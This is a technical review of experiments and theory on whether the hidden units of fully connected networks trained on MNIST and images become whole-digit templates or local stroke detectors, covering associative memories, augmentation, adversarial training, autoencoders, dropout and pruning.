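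The network learns to recognise the digits in roughly the order their templates appear. The 4s come at around pass 1,000, then 9, 7, 5 and 6 at around pass 1,300, and the rest later. The order varies a little between runs, but 1, 4 and 9 usually come early and 0 and 2 last. At n = 3, the units instead spread over most of the digits at once. The network recognises only 1s for about the first 370 passes, then begins to recognise some examples of almost every digit.

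A weight picture from the middle of training can therefore be misleading in a steep network, because a unit that looks like a blend of several digits may be about to split off as a template for one of them. Too high a temperature can stop the splitting early. As Boukacem and colleagues raised the temperature, templates for 0 and 2 disappeared first, then those for 3 and 8, until only templates for 1 were left.

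Boukacem and colleagues also analysed a network with two memories and two training digits. If both digits belong to the same class, a high power and temperature can produce a memory that contains only one of them. A small contribution from the other digit remains even at the highest settings when the digits belong to different classes. A template for 4 may therefore keep a trace of the 9s that the network has to distinguish from 4s.

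*Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (Thériault and Tantari, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for such splits in a related model. Copying one hidden unit of a small network that has converged, and giving each copy half of the original class weight, produces a larger network that is also at a point where the error has zero gradient. The paper proves that this point is a saddle if a setting that controls how sharply units compete is high enough, so moving the two copies apart in the right way lowers the error. Identical units are therefore unstable, which helps to explain why they separate into different templates.

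### Digit-like memories at a low power

A high power isn't always necessary for digit-like memories. Zhen, Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Unsupervised prototype learning in an associative-memory network*, trained a generalised Hopfield network without labels by making the training images more probable than other patterns. They used 500 memories and black-and-white versions of the MNIST images. The memories formed ten clusters, each containing handwritten forms of one digit. Zhen and colleagues write that they always found prototypes "for any p > 2", where p is the power, but the MNIST memories they show come from a network with p = 2.

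They suggest that the difference from Krotov and Hopfield's result may be due to the training objective. A classifier only has to find what distinguishes the digits, while a network trained to make its images probable has to represent the rest of each image too. This is plausible for higher powers, but it can't fully explain the result at p = 2. Zhen and colleagues use a plain square without a cut-off at zero, so, as in bilinear networks, very different sets of weights can give the same result. On two pixels, for example,

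v₁² + v₂² = ½(v₁ + v₂)² + ½(v₁ − v₂)²

The left side has one memory for each pixel, while each memory on the right covers both. The two sets assign the same energy, and therefore the same probability, to every image. The penalty on large weights is also the same, since the squared weights sum to 2 on both sides. A set of mixtures can likewise replace a set of digit-like memories without changing the objective. The digit shapes at p = 2 must therefore also depend on how training starts and proceeds. ReLU doesn't generally allow such exchanges, because it treats positive and negative sums differently.

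"Prototype" has yet another meaning for the classical Hopfield network. If the network stores many similar patterns, it may develop a stable state that represents all of them, even though it never stored that state. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) note in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* that this mechanism is very different from the one in dense associative memories. These prototypes are states of the whole network, so we can't tell from them whether a hidden unit's weights look like a digit.

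### Competition and sharing in newer models

Thériault and Tantari's model learns templates largely because of its design. At most one hidden unit can be active at a time, and each unit represents a cluster of similar images. After training on MNIST with labels, the units' weights look like digits, and each unit has a probability for every class.

Thériault and Tantari also tested whether the network uses these units as templates. They assigned each test image the most likely class of the memory it most resembled. This rule predicted about 98% of the network's answers. It matched about 99% of the correct answers but only about 70% of the wrong ones, so several memories probably matter more when an image is hard to classify. The test is more informative than a picture because it checks the template explanation against the network's answers.

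With 1,000 hidden units, the network was about 96% accurate. That is similar to the nearest-neighbour classifiers in the MNIST table, but well below the 98.2% of Krotov and Hopfield's network with n = 30. With fixed settings for the sharpness of the competition, accuracy ranged from 79% to 91%. It reached 96% only when the network learned this setting under a modified objective.

Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham removed the competition between hidden units in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026). They used a threshold activation function, so each hidden unit outputs 1 if its input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Several units can be active together, and the network reconstructs an image by adding up their weight pictures.

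Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues trained a network with only 50 hidden units to reconstruct the 60,000 MNIST training images, and it formed 57,913 different stable states for them. If each unit had stood for one whole image, the network could have stored only 50. Different images of a 6 activated different but overlapping groups of units, and the same unit could contribute to many images. The researchers describe the units as basic components that many memories share.

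A threshold function stops growing once a unit is active, so it belongs with the sigmoid at n = 1 in Krotov and Hopfield's scheme. Under that scheme, we would expect shared components at such a low power. But the small number of units also forces them to share components, and the network received no labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function.

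## Experiments that change the training data or the training goal

Even with the same activation function, a fully connected layer can learn very different units depending on the training images and on whether the network is trained to classify digits or reproduce them.

### Bent, stretched and thickened digits

Sato, Nishimura and Yokoi (2015), in *APAC*, trained the same ReLU network in two ways. It had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 2,500 and 2,000 units, and ten outputs. One version trained on the ordinary MNIST images. For the other, a program altered every image at random just before the network used it:

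- It shifted, stretched, slanted and tilted the whole digit, as if someone had photographed the page at an angle.
- It bent the strokes with an elastic distortion, which moves neighbouring pixels in similar directions.
- It thickened the lines in a quarter of cases and thinned them in another quarter.

Researchers call this data augmentation. The program used each altered image only once. Training lasted 15,000 passes, so this network received about 900 million different images, while the other received the same 60,000 repeatedly.

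The network trained on the original digits misclassified 1.49% of the test images, and the one trained on altered digits misclassified 0.29%. Sato and colleagues then made 16,384 altered copies of each test image and combined the network's predictions for them, which lowered the error to 0.26%. This last step didn't change the weights, so it didn't affect what the units learned. Training on altered images has produced a large gain in another network too. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) mentions an earlier and larger fully connected network that reached 0.35% with deformed digits.

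Sato and colleagues also show the weights of randomly selected first-layer units from each network. They found only global patterns in the network trained on the original digits, but found patterns sensitive to local features in the one trained on altered digits.

The evidence for this second difference is weaker. The drop from 149 mistakes to 29 on 10,000 test images is far too large to be chance, but Sato and colleagues judged the patterns by eye, without measuring their spread or counting the local units, and they trained each network only once. Leftover starting weights may also exaggerate the contrast. Altered digits put ink on pixels that are blank in every original image, so training on them changes more of the weights. The network trained on the originals could keep more of its random starting weights, which would make its units look more spread out than they are.

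Still, deformation should favour local units, because a template responds strongly only when all the parts of a digit line up with it at once. Suppose a digit has four strokes, and bending can put each stroke in one of three positions, independently of the others. The digit then has 3⁴ = 81 versions, and matching each of them closely would take 81 templates. Stroke detectors could cover the same versions with 4 × 3 = 12 units, and other digits with similar strokes could share them. Without bending, the digit would need four stroke detectors but only one template.

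This argument works only if the strokes move separately. If the whole digit shifts to one of three positions, three templates cover every case. Consistent with this, shifting the digits made similar patterns appear at several positions in the bilinear networks of Pearce and colleagues. Thicker lines disturb both templates and stroke detectors. So of the three alterations, elastic distortion should do the most to make units local, but Sato and colleagues didn't test the three separately.

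### Global patterns and overfitting

Sato and colleagues infer from the global patterns that the network trained on the original digits had overfitted, and they call local features a key to avoiding overfitting. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that don't help with new ones. The usual sign is a much lower error on the training images than on the test images.

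Overfitting is plausible, since the network has about 7 million parameters and only 60,000 training images. But Sato and colleagues do not report training errors, so the gap between training and test error is unknown. Their inference also rests on two networks that differ in both their pictures and their errors. Deformation could have caused both differences without either causing the other, because the extra variety improves accuracy on new digits and the moving strokes make local detectors useful.

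Other networks have global weights but show no clear sign of overfitting. A linear classifier, whose weights are digit-shaped, has a high error because ten templates are too few, not because it has memorised the training images. Krotov and Hopfield's steepest network learned mostly templates, but its test error was only slightly higher than their ReLU network's.

Sato and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and this result also counts against their inference. Training on altered photographs reduced the test error from 55.96% to 23.20%. The improved network contained local detectors for grey edges, but also units that compared colours across a wide area. Global patterns can therefore appear in a network that handles new images better, so they are not a reliable sign of overfitting.

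### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image with a small change designed to make a network give the wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated such changes quickly with the formula

change = ε × sign(∂J/∂x)

where J is the network's error and x is the image. Every pixel becomes lighter or darker by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the error. On MNIST they used ε = 0.25, with pixels between 0 and 1, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

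In adversarial training, the network also learns from images like these. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the original and altered images equal importance in the training objective, and recalculated the alterations as the network's weights changed.

They used fully connected maxout networks, in which each unit computes several weighted sums and passes on only the largest. Each unit therefore has several sets of weights to view as images, instead of one. *Piecewise Linear Multilayer Perceptrons and Dropout* (2013) tests these units on MNIST with five sums per unit, so each layer's 1,200 sums produce 240 outputs.

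Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the error on ordinary test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer, had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and an average of 0.782% over five runs with it. The error on adversarial examples fell much more, from 89.4% to 17.9%. The researchers also report that the weights became "significantly more localized and interpretable", but they support this with pictures and don't measure how localized the weights are.

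A simplified calculation suggests why this kind of training might favour local units. If someone attacks a single weighted sum in this way, the sum falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|)

Take two units whose squared weights both add up to 1:

- The wide unit has 400 weights of size 0.05. They are positive on the 100 pixels that make up a digit and negative on the 300 pixels around it.
- The narrow unit has 25 weights of 0.2, all positive, along one thick stroke.

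If the ink matches the positive weights exactly, both units have a weighted sum of 5. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the wide unit's sum by 5, to zero, but the narrow unit's by only 1.25.

Random noise of the same size affects the two units equally. If each pixel changes by +0.25 or −0.25 at random, most of the changes cancel out. The standard deviation of the change in the sum depends only on the squared weights and is 0.25 for both units. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks with random noise. These still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained in the usual way. These error rates don't show whether random noise left the weights more spread out.

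The calculation assumes an attack on each hidden unit, but a real attack targets the error of the whole network. The formula also doesn't depend on where the weights are, so by this formula 25 weights scattered over the whole digit would resist the attack as well as 25 weights along one stroke. If adversarial training produces compact strokes, part of the reason must be that neighbouring pixels in the images tend to be inked together.

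A common penalty on large weights, known as L1, also uses the sum of absolute weights. For a classifier with two classes and no hidden layer, Goodfellow and colleagues show that adversarial training subtracts ε times this sum from the margin by which the correct class wins. The main difference from the L1 penalty is that this effect can fade once the classifier makes confident predictions. When they trained maxout networks with an L1 penalty on the first layer instead, a strength of 0.0025 left the error on the training images above 5%. Weaker settings allowed the networks to train successfully but did not improve accuracy on new images.

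A network's resistance to attack doesn't show which kind of unit it has learned. Krotov and Hopfield's steep networks learned templates and resisted many altered images, while the maxout network that resisted attack had more local weights. The two experiments used different attacks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

Later work on related questions has not examined the spread of weights in digit networks. According to *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the evidence that robust networks are easier to interpret is mostly qualitative. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2019) tries to measure interpretability by scoring how consistently the units of convolutional networks respond to particular visual concepts in photographs. Adversarial training raised the scores on adversarial images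 but made little difference to the scores over all images.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) studies a fully connected MNIST network. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy on malicious images from 23.66% to 82.66%. The paper compares the sizes of explanations for individual predictions, but these sizes don't show how far each unit's weights extend across the image.

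### Learning to reproduce 2s

A network that has to represent whole images can't learn only what distinguishes the digits, as Zhen and colleagues suggested for associative memories. Its hidden units together have to account for all of the ink.

One example is Hinton's network for 2s, whose hidden units became mostly local during training. It is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns to assign high probability to images like those it was trained on. Its 100 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, switch on or off in response to an image, and the network can then rebuild the image from the active units using the same connections. Adding together a subset of the units' features reproduced any 2 very accurately.

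Local features are well suited to a training set that contains a single digit, even though such a set should be the most likely to encourage whole-digit templates and full connection would have allowed them. People write 2s in many ways, and 100 parts can combine to form far more shapes than the 100 that 100 templates could represent.

The example doesn't show whether the units are class-selective, because there is only one class. It also has no matching classifier for comparison, so it can't show how much of the locality comes from the goal of reproducing images.

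### Restoring damaged digits

An autoencoder is another kind of network that reproduces its input. It converts the image into hidden activities and then back into pixels. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged image and is trained to restore the original.

In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) trained several denoising autoencoders on MNIST, each with a different share of randomly chosen pixels set to zero. All the networks started from the same random weights, so the same unit can be compared across them.

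With undamaged images, most weight pictures looked random, and only a few units detected small blobs of ink. Reproducing images is therefore not enough to produce stroke detectors. With more damage, many more units showed a clear structure, with some detecting strokes in one place and direction and others detecting larger parts of digits, such as loops. Units that detected blobs at low damage often detected strokes at higher damage, with about the same position and orientation.

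Vincent and colleagues explain that restoring a badly damaged image requires evidence from a wider area. If the damage erases 10% of the pixels, a pixel in the middle of a stroke loses both of its neighbours along the stroke only about 1% of the time. If it erases 50%, both are missing about 25% of the time. A detector that covers three pixels on each side would still have some evidence in about 94% of those cases.

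Training on altered images can make hidden units more or less local, depending on the alteration. Erasing pixels made the units of an autoencoder less local. It removes nearby evidence, so distant pixels become more useful. Bending the digits seems to have made the units of a classifier more local. Bending moves the parts of a digit relative to each other, which makes distant pixels less reliable as evidence.

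Noise also has effects that a penalty on squared weights (weight decay) can't reproduce. The two are equivalent for linear models, but in non-linear networks noise is equivalent to a penalty only when the noise is very small, and that penalty is not simply on squared weights. Vincent and colleagues compared noise with weight decay by training autoencoders with 200 hidden units on small patches of photographs. The units became edge detectors with enough noise, but no edge detectors appeared at any of the ten strengths of weight decay they tried. Weight decay may have a different effect on digits.

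### Limiting the number of active units

Another way to control the size of the features is to limit how many hidden units can contribute to each image. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST, but let only k of them remain active at a time. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network computes the activity of every hidden unit, z = Wᵀx + b.
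2. It keeps the k largest activities and sets the others to zero.
3. It rebuilds the image as x̂ = Wz + b′. This adds up the weight pictures of the active units, each multiplied by the unit's activity.
4. It adjusts the weights of the active units to reduce the squared difference between x̂ and the original image x.

Because the first and third steps use the same weights, W, a unit's weight picture shows both what raises its activity and what it adds to the rebuilt image. This makes the picture easier to interpret than in a classifier, where a large weight may serve only to cancel a disturbance.

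Makhzani and Frey found very local features with k = 100 and longer strokes with k = 40. With k = 10, the features were too global to divide a digit into parts.

Simple arithmetic helps explain the trend. Suppose a digit has 120 inked pixels and the units don't overlap. If 100 units are active, each has to supply only about one pixel on average. With 40 active units the average is three pixels, and with ten it is 12. A single active unit would have to supply the whole digit. Real units overlap and can have negative weights, so these numbers are only illustrative, but when fewer units are active, each still has to cover more of the image.

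At k = 1, the network could produce only 1,000 different shapes, ignoring differences in strength, so each unit would have to represent a group of similar digits. Makhzani and Frey saw something like this early in training when k was as low as 15. The network assigned individual units to groups of images, much as a clustering method does, and then kept activating the same units while the others stopped learning. To prevent this, they started with k = 100 and lowered it gradually during the first half of training.

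To test how useful the features were, Makhzani and Frey fixed the weights and trained a linear classifier on the hidden activities.

| Input to the linear classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.20% |
| Features learned with k = 40 | 1.54% |
| Features learned with k = 25 | 1.35% |
| Features learned with k = 10 | 2.10% |

The best result came from an intermediate setting. Features tend to become more global as k falls, so those learned with k = 25 are probably less local than those learned with k = 40, yet they gave a lower error. This is further evidence against a simple rule that local features generalise better. Makhzani and Frey consider the very local features from k = 100 too primitive for a linear classifier to combine well enough, but suggest using them as a starting point for deeper networks.

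For classification, the network kept more units active than during training. With k = 25, for example, it kept the 75 largest activities. The error rates therefore depend on the number of active units as well as the weights.

The results agree with those from associative memories, where Krotov and Hopfield's steep activation functions made it easier for one unit to dominate and the units became templates. A small k likewise leaves only a few units to represent each image, and their features cover more of the image. But Makhzani and Frey trained the features without labels and didn't test whether each unit responded to one class, so the broad features at k = 10 may not be templates for particular digits.

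Researchers still use this design, now often to study other networks. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies it with k = 32 to the internal activity of a convolutional network for photographs. Its inputs are that activity instead of digit images, so the paper doesn't retest the relationship between k and the size of digit features.

### Dropout

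Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, compared digit classifiers trained with and without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Each network had two hidden layers of 500 units, and the paper shows 100 randomly chosen first-layer units from each. The units trained with dropout look like strokes, while the others are hard to interpret.

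Hinton and colleagues explain that in ordinary training, a unit can come to depend on specific other units to correct its mistakes. Dropout makes this dependence unreliable because any of those units may be missing, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations.

Dropout also improved accuracy. The best published result for a standard fully connected network was 160 errors on the 10,000 test images. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 by switching off half of the hidden units at each step and limiting the size of each unit's incoming weights. Switching off 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. They introduced the weight limit together with dropout, so some of the improvement may be due to the limit.

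Dropout affects the pictures differently in different networks. In later experiments with restricted Boltzmann machines, it produced coarser features than ordinary training, which produced sharply defined strokes. Pearce and colleagues found that dropout had little effect on the eigenvectors of bilinear networks. Gale and colleagues found that heavy dropout increased the number of single-class units. Their result doesn't conflict with the appearance of strokes, because they measured class selectivity.

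### The effects side by side

The effects in the table are based on descriptions of pictures of the weights. None of these experiments measured the spread of digit features with a number such as the inverse participation ratio.

| Change in training | Network | Effect on spread | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformed digits | Sato and colleagues' classifier with 2,500 and 2,000 hidden units | From global to local | By eye, from randomly selected units in one training run per condition |
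| Adversarial examples | Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout classifier | More local | By eye, from selected weight pictures |
| Reproducing 2s without labels | Hinton's restricted Boltzmann machine with 100 hidden units | Mostly local | By eye, without a matching classifier |
| More erased pixels | Vincent and colleagues' denoising autoencoders | From random patterns and small blobs to strokes and digit parts | By eye, with the same starting weights at each damage level |
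| Fewer active units | Makhzani and Frey's autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units | From very local to global | By eye, at several values of k |
| Dropout | Hinton and colleagues' classifier with two layers of 500 hidden units | From hard to interpret to stroke-like | By eye, from 100 random units per network |

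## Theory and pruning experiments on when local units appear without convolution

Several of these changes in training produced stroke-like units, although the architecture of a fully connected network does not encode which pixels are neighbours. A short proof shows that if training favours compact groups of pixels, that preference must come from the images.

### A proof with scrambled pixels

Let x be an image written as a list of pixel values, and let P be a fixed shuffle, so Px contains the same values in a different order. As a matrix, P has a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere. Its transpose Pᵀ puts the pixels back in their original order, so PᵀP leaves any list unchanged.

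Network A trains on the images x and starts with first-layer weights W. Network B trains on the scrambled images Px and starts with first-layer weights WPᵀ, so each weight has moved with its pixel. The two networks are otherwise identical.

1. Their weighted sums are equal at the start, because (WPᵀ)(Px) = W(PᵀP)x = Wx. All hidden activities, outputs and errors are therefore equal too.
2. The gradient for A's first layer is δxᵀ, where δ lists how fast the error changes with each unit's weighted sum. B has the same δ, so its gradient is δ(Px)ᵀ = δxᵀPᵀ.
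3. After a step of size η, A has the weights W − ηδxᵀ. B has WPᵀ − ηδxᵀPᵀ = (W − ηδxᵀ)Pᵀ, which is again a shuffled copy of A's weights. The biases and later layers receive identical updates.

The same argument applies to every later step, so throughout training B's weights are W′ = WPᵀ, where W is now A's current weight matrix, and the two networks make the same predictions.

Three pixels are enough to see this happen. Suppose the shuffle turns (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₃, x₁, x₂), and ηδ is 0.2 for one hidden unit:

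| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 1, 0) |
| Starting weights | (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.2, −0.1) |
| Weighted sum | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weights after one step | (0, −0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, −0.1) |

Real experiments draw the starting weights at random instead of copying them from another network. If they draw every first-layer weight independently from the same distribution, WPᵀ is exactly as likely a starting point as W, so training on scrambled digits produces the same range of networks, with the same accuracies, as training on ordinary digits. If a unit becomes a compact stroke detector on ordinary digits, its counterpart on scrambled digits has the same weights on pixels scattered over the image.

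Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, extend the proof beyond plain gradient descent to Adam and AdaGrad, two common methods that adapt the step size for each weight, and to penalties on the squares or absolute values of the weights. All of these apply the same rule to every pixel's weight. The proof also holds if the digits are bent or shifted before they are scrambled, since this only changes which images the network receives.

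Plain gradient descent has an even stronger symmetry if the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve. Li and colleagues point out that the argument then works when P is any rotation, an operation that mixes the pixels but preserves lengths and angles. So this training has no built-in bias even towards using few pixels. For example, a 45° rotation turns the weights (1, 0), which use one pixel, into about (0.71, 0.71), which use two. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, so a penalty on squared weights is the same for both. The absolute values add up to 1 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second, so an L1 penalty favours the single pixel. But it doesn't favour two adjacent pixels over two at opposite corners.

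### The cost in training examples

This symmetry can make some tasks require many training examples. In Li and colleagues' first task, each image has d pixels, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. If training has the rotation symmetry, the network's answer for a new image can depend only on the training labels and on the image's overlaps with the training images. With fewer than d/2 training images, at least half of the pixels are zero in every training image. A new image that uses one of those pixels has zero overlap with the whole training set, so the network gives the same answer whether the pixel is +1 or −1 and is wrong half the time. It therefore gets at least a quarter of all new images wrong. For 784 pixels, 391 examples are not enough, although a rule that adds up the pixels could be learned from one.

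Their main result uses images whose pixel values are drawn independently from a bell curve. The label records whether the sum of squared pixel values is larger for the first half of the pixels than for the second. To get the error below a certain fixed level, any rotation-symmetric training method needs a number of examples that grows with d², while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d.

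The bound grows as d² because a rotation-symmetric method performs equally well on every rotated version of the task, so in effect it must be able to learn all of them. Rotations in d dimensions have d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, and each label provides at most one bit of information for choosing between them. Going from 14 × 14 to 28 × 28 pixels quadruples d and multiplies the bound by about 16. The proof doesn't specify the constant in front of d², so it doesn't give the number of examples needed at either size.

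Adam breaks the rotation symmetry but not the shuffle symmetry, and the proven gap in the number of training examples needed shrinks to order d. The task here does concern neighbours, since the network must tell whether the two lit pixels in a row of d are adjacent or have one dark pixel between them. Shuffling the pixels can often leave all the training images unchanged while turning a new adjacent pair into a separated one, so a shuffle-symmetric method can't classify both correctly. Such a method needs at least d/10 training examples to bring its average error down to a quarter, or 79 for a row of 784 pixels. A convolutional network that fits nine training examples has at least a 99% chance of making no errors on new images.

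Li and colleagues also trained networks to compare the strength of two colour channels, on noise and on photographs. The convolutional networks were consistently more accurate with the same number of training examples. But these tasks are artificial, and the theorems don't imply an equally large gap for digits. The theorems also concern how many examples a network needs to reach a given accuracy, so they don't show what the hidden units of a successful network look like.

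### Local connections without shared weights

*Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) describes a task for which small receptive fields are enough, even without a convolutional network's shared weights. The input is a row of n values, each −1 or +1, and the label depends only on k consecutive values somewhere in the row.

They prove that gradient descent can train a convolutional network on this task with a number of units and steps polynomial in n, provided k is no more than about log n. The central step of the proof does not use weight sharing, so it also holds for a locally connected network, in which each unit takes input from a small patch but has its own weights.

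A fully connected network fails on one version of the task, in which the values are random and the label is the product of the k chosen ones. Because the initialization favors no position, the first gradient is no larger on average for k consecutive values than for k values scattered along the row. Gradient descent would therefore have to find the right set among all sets of k values. With n = 784 and k = 10, there are about 2 × 10²² sets, and only 775 are consecutive. The bound on the average squared gradient is roughly inversely proportional to the number of sets, so the weights hardly move from their starting values unless the network is enormous.

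The proof assumes that the values are independent, so the data contain no information about which positions are neighbours. No single value is informative about the label on its own, either. MNIST differs in both respects, since neighbouring pixels are correlated and a linear classifier gets 88% of the digits right. The proof for convolutional networks also uses unusual starting weights, though Malach and Shalev-Shwartz expect a similar result with ordinary ones.

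In their experiment, they placed up to 19 handwritten MNIST digits in a row, each scaled and cropped to 24 × 8 pixels, and had networks classify the sum of the middle three as even or odd. All the networks had one hidden layer with 1,024 ReLU units. The convolutional and locally connected networks, whose units each took input from three digits, performed well on rows of every length. The fully connected network got worse as the rows grew longer and performed at chance with 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the fully connected network did much better than the others on short rows, but all of them did poorly on long ones.

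Small receptive fields therefore help when the relevant pixels are close together. In a single centred digit, the relevant pixels spread over most of the drawing area and few other pixels vary, so the digit resembles a short row more than a long one.

### Principal and independent components

The shuffling proof allows the missing information to come from the images, but pixel covariances alone don't favour local units, even though they reveal which pixels are neighbours.

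Two standard methods of data analysis show the difference. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sums of pixels that vary most from image to image, using only the covariances. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds weighted sums whose values are distributed as unlike a bell curve as possible. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied both to 50,000 small photographs. The principal components were waves extending across the whole image, while the independent components were mostly local.

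Take two independent pixels, each equally likely to be −1 or +1. A common measure of departure from a bell curve is the excess kurtosis. For values with an average of zero, it is

excess kurtosis = average of x⁴ / (average of x²)² − 3

which is 0 for a bell curve, negative for flatter or two-valued distributions, and positive for distributions with rare extreme values.

| Weighted sum | Possible values | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
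|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1, +1 | 1 | −2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | −1.41, 0 (half the time), +1.41 | 1 | −1 |

The two sums have equal variance, so PCA can't distinguish them. ICA selects x₁, which uses a single pixel. If the two pixels had followed bell curves instead, every weighted sum of them would have followed one too, and ICA couldn't have distinguished the sums either.

ICA uses higher-order statistics, which are averages of products of three or more pixels that can't be worked out from the pixels' averages and covariances. The sharp edges of objects in photographs produce them. Gaussian images, in which all pixels jointly follow a bell curve, have none and look blurred.

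### Synthetic images with sharp edges

Ingrosso and Goldt used this contrast to make a fully connected network learn local units from labelled images. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, they generated 28 × 28 images of random blotches by drawing a smooth Gaussian image, then passing each pixel through a function that levels off at both ends. Strengthening this second step brought the pixels closer to having only two values and sharpened the edges between light and dark. The two classes differed only in the distance over which pixel values stayed similar, which was about twice as long in one class as in the other.

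A network with 100 hidden units classified more than 98% of the images correctly. Even under these favourable conditions, only about half of its units became local, and these responded to the images with larger blotches. The other units were global, with wave-like weights covering the whole image, and detected the finer blotches.

When networks were trained on Gaussian images with the same covariances, none of the units became local, and their inverse participation ratio stayed near zero throughout training, though accuracy was only slightly lower. The covariances matched exactly by construction, so these differences must come from the higher-order statistics.

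Like convolutional filters, the local units also had weights with similar shapes at different positions, and their centres were spread out so that together they covered the image. A convolutional network trained on a one-dimensional version of the task learned filters that closely resembled the local units. For this comparison, the researchers used 100,000 training images per pixel, which would be 40 million for a 20 × 20 image.

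To find the cause, Ingrosso and Goldt analysed a single unit with a simplified activation function. Its weights change under the influence of two terms. One contains the covariances C, and the other contains what remains of the average product of four pixels after subtracting everything the covariances explain:

ΔTᵢⱼₖₗ = average of xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ − CᵢⱼCₖₗ − CᵢₖCⱼₗ − CᵢₗCⱼₖ

For a single pixel taken four times, with values −1 and +1, this term is 1 − 3 = −2, the excess kurtosis in the table above. It is always zero for Gaussian images. When Ingrosso and Goldt left it out, the unit never became local, no matter how sharp the edges were. They also found that the full network learns from the covariances first, and that its units become local only once the higher-order statistics begin to affect training.

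### How one region of weights outgrows the rest

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant worked out the condition for a single ReLU unit in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*. Early in training, its weights change at a rate proportional to

φ(Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the two classes and the function φ acts on each pixel separately. Because distant pixels are nearly independent, each entry of Σ₁w is a blend of the weights around one pixel. The right-hand term mainly limits the overall size of the weights, and φ determines their shape.

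Suppose the blended weights are 0.5 in one region and 0.25 in another. With φ(a) = a, the first region would grow twice as fast. With φ(a) = a + a³, it grows about 2.4 times as fast, so the gap widens and the weights gather in one place. With φ(a) = a − a³, it grows 1.6 times as fast, and the weights stay spread out. The real φ depends on how the pixel values are distributed. It curves upwards, like a + a³, if their excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative, and downwards, like a − a³, if it is sufficiently positive.

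Simulations supported the prediction. The researchers trained a single unit from 30 random starts at each of many kurtosis values. The inverse participation ratio was close to 1 for images with negative excess kurtosis and close to 0 for those with positive excess kurtosis. In 26 of 28 further runs, the equation also predicted the exact pixel where the weights would peak.

Non-Gaussian inputs aren't enough to produce local units. The paper proves that inputs from a large family of distributions with elliptical contours lead to wave-like weights under mild conditions. Some of these distributions have tails so heavy that the kurtosis of the unit's weighted sum is infinite.

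Networks with ten hidden units mostly followed the same rule. With fixed outgoing weights, all the units became sharply local when the pixels had an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and wave-like when it was 3.28. When training also changed the outgoing weights, the local units were less sharp, and some units remained wave-like even when the pixels' excess kurtosis was negative.

### Pruning networks trained on photographs

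These experiments used artificial images. On real photographs, researchers have obtained local units from a fully connected network by repeatedly removing its smallest weights. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, used ImageNet32, a set of almost 1.3 million colour photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Their network had three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The procedure, called iterative magnitude pruning, is a loop:

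1. Train the network.
2. In each hidden layer, remove the 30% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Rewind the surviving weights to the values they had early in the first training run, after 1,000 of its 100,000 steps.
4. Train again with the removed weights fixed at zero, and repeat.

Each round leaves 70% of the remaining weights, so ten rounds leave 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of the original weights. A unit's mask is the set of its connections that survive.

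Pruning 99% of the weights raised the network's accuracy from less than 9% to more than 12%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The surviving connections of a first-layer unit were mostly close together, most clearly in the units with the most connections. Many of these units' masks formed horizontal or vertical bars, with positive and negative weights alternating across the bar as in an edge detector, and similar detectors appeared at different positions. Some masks were less compact and had two mirror-image parts or ran along the border. Units with only about 20 connections showed little structure, but removing them reduced accuracy much more slowly than removing the highly connected units.

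Pellegrini and Biroli repeated the experiment with smaller training sets, down to 2% of the photographs. As the sets shrank, pruning stopped improving accuracy and the masks lost their compact shape. They interpret this as an effect of noise, with the size of a weight depending more on chance when there are few images.

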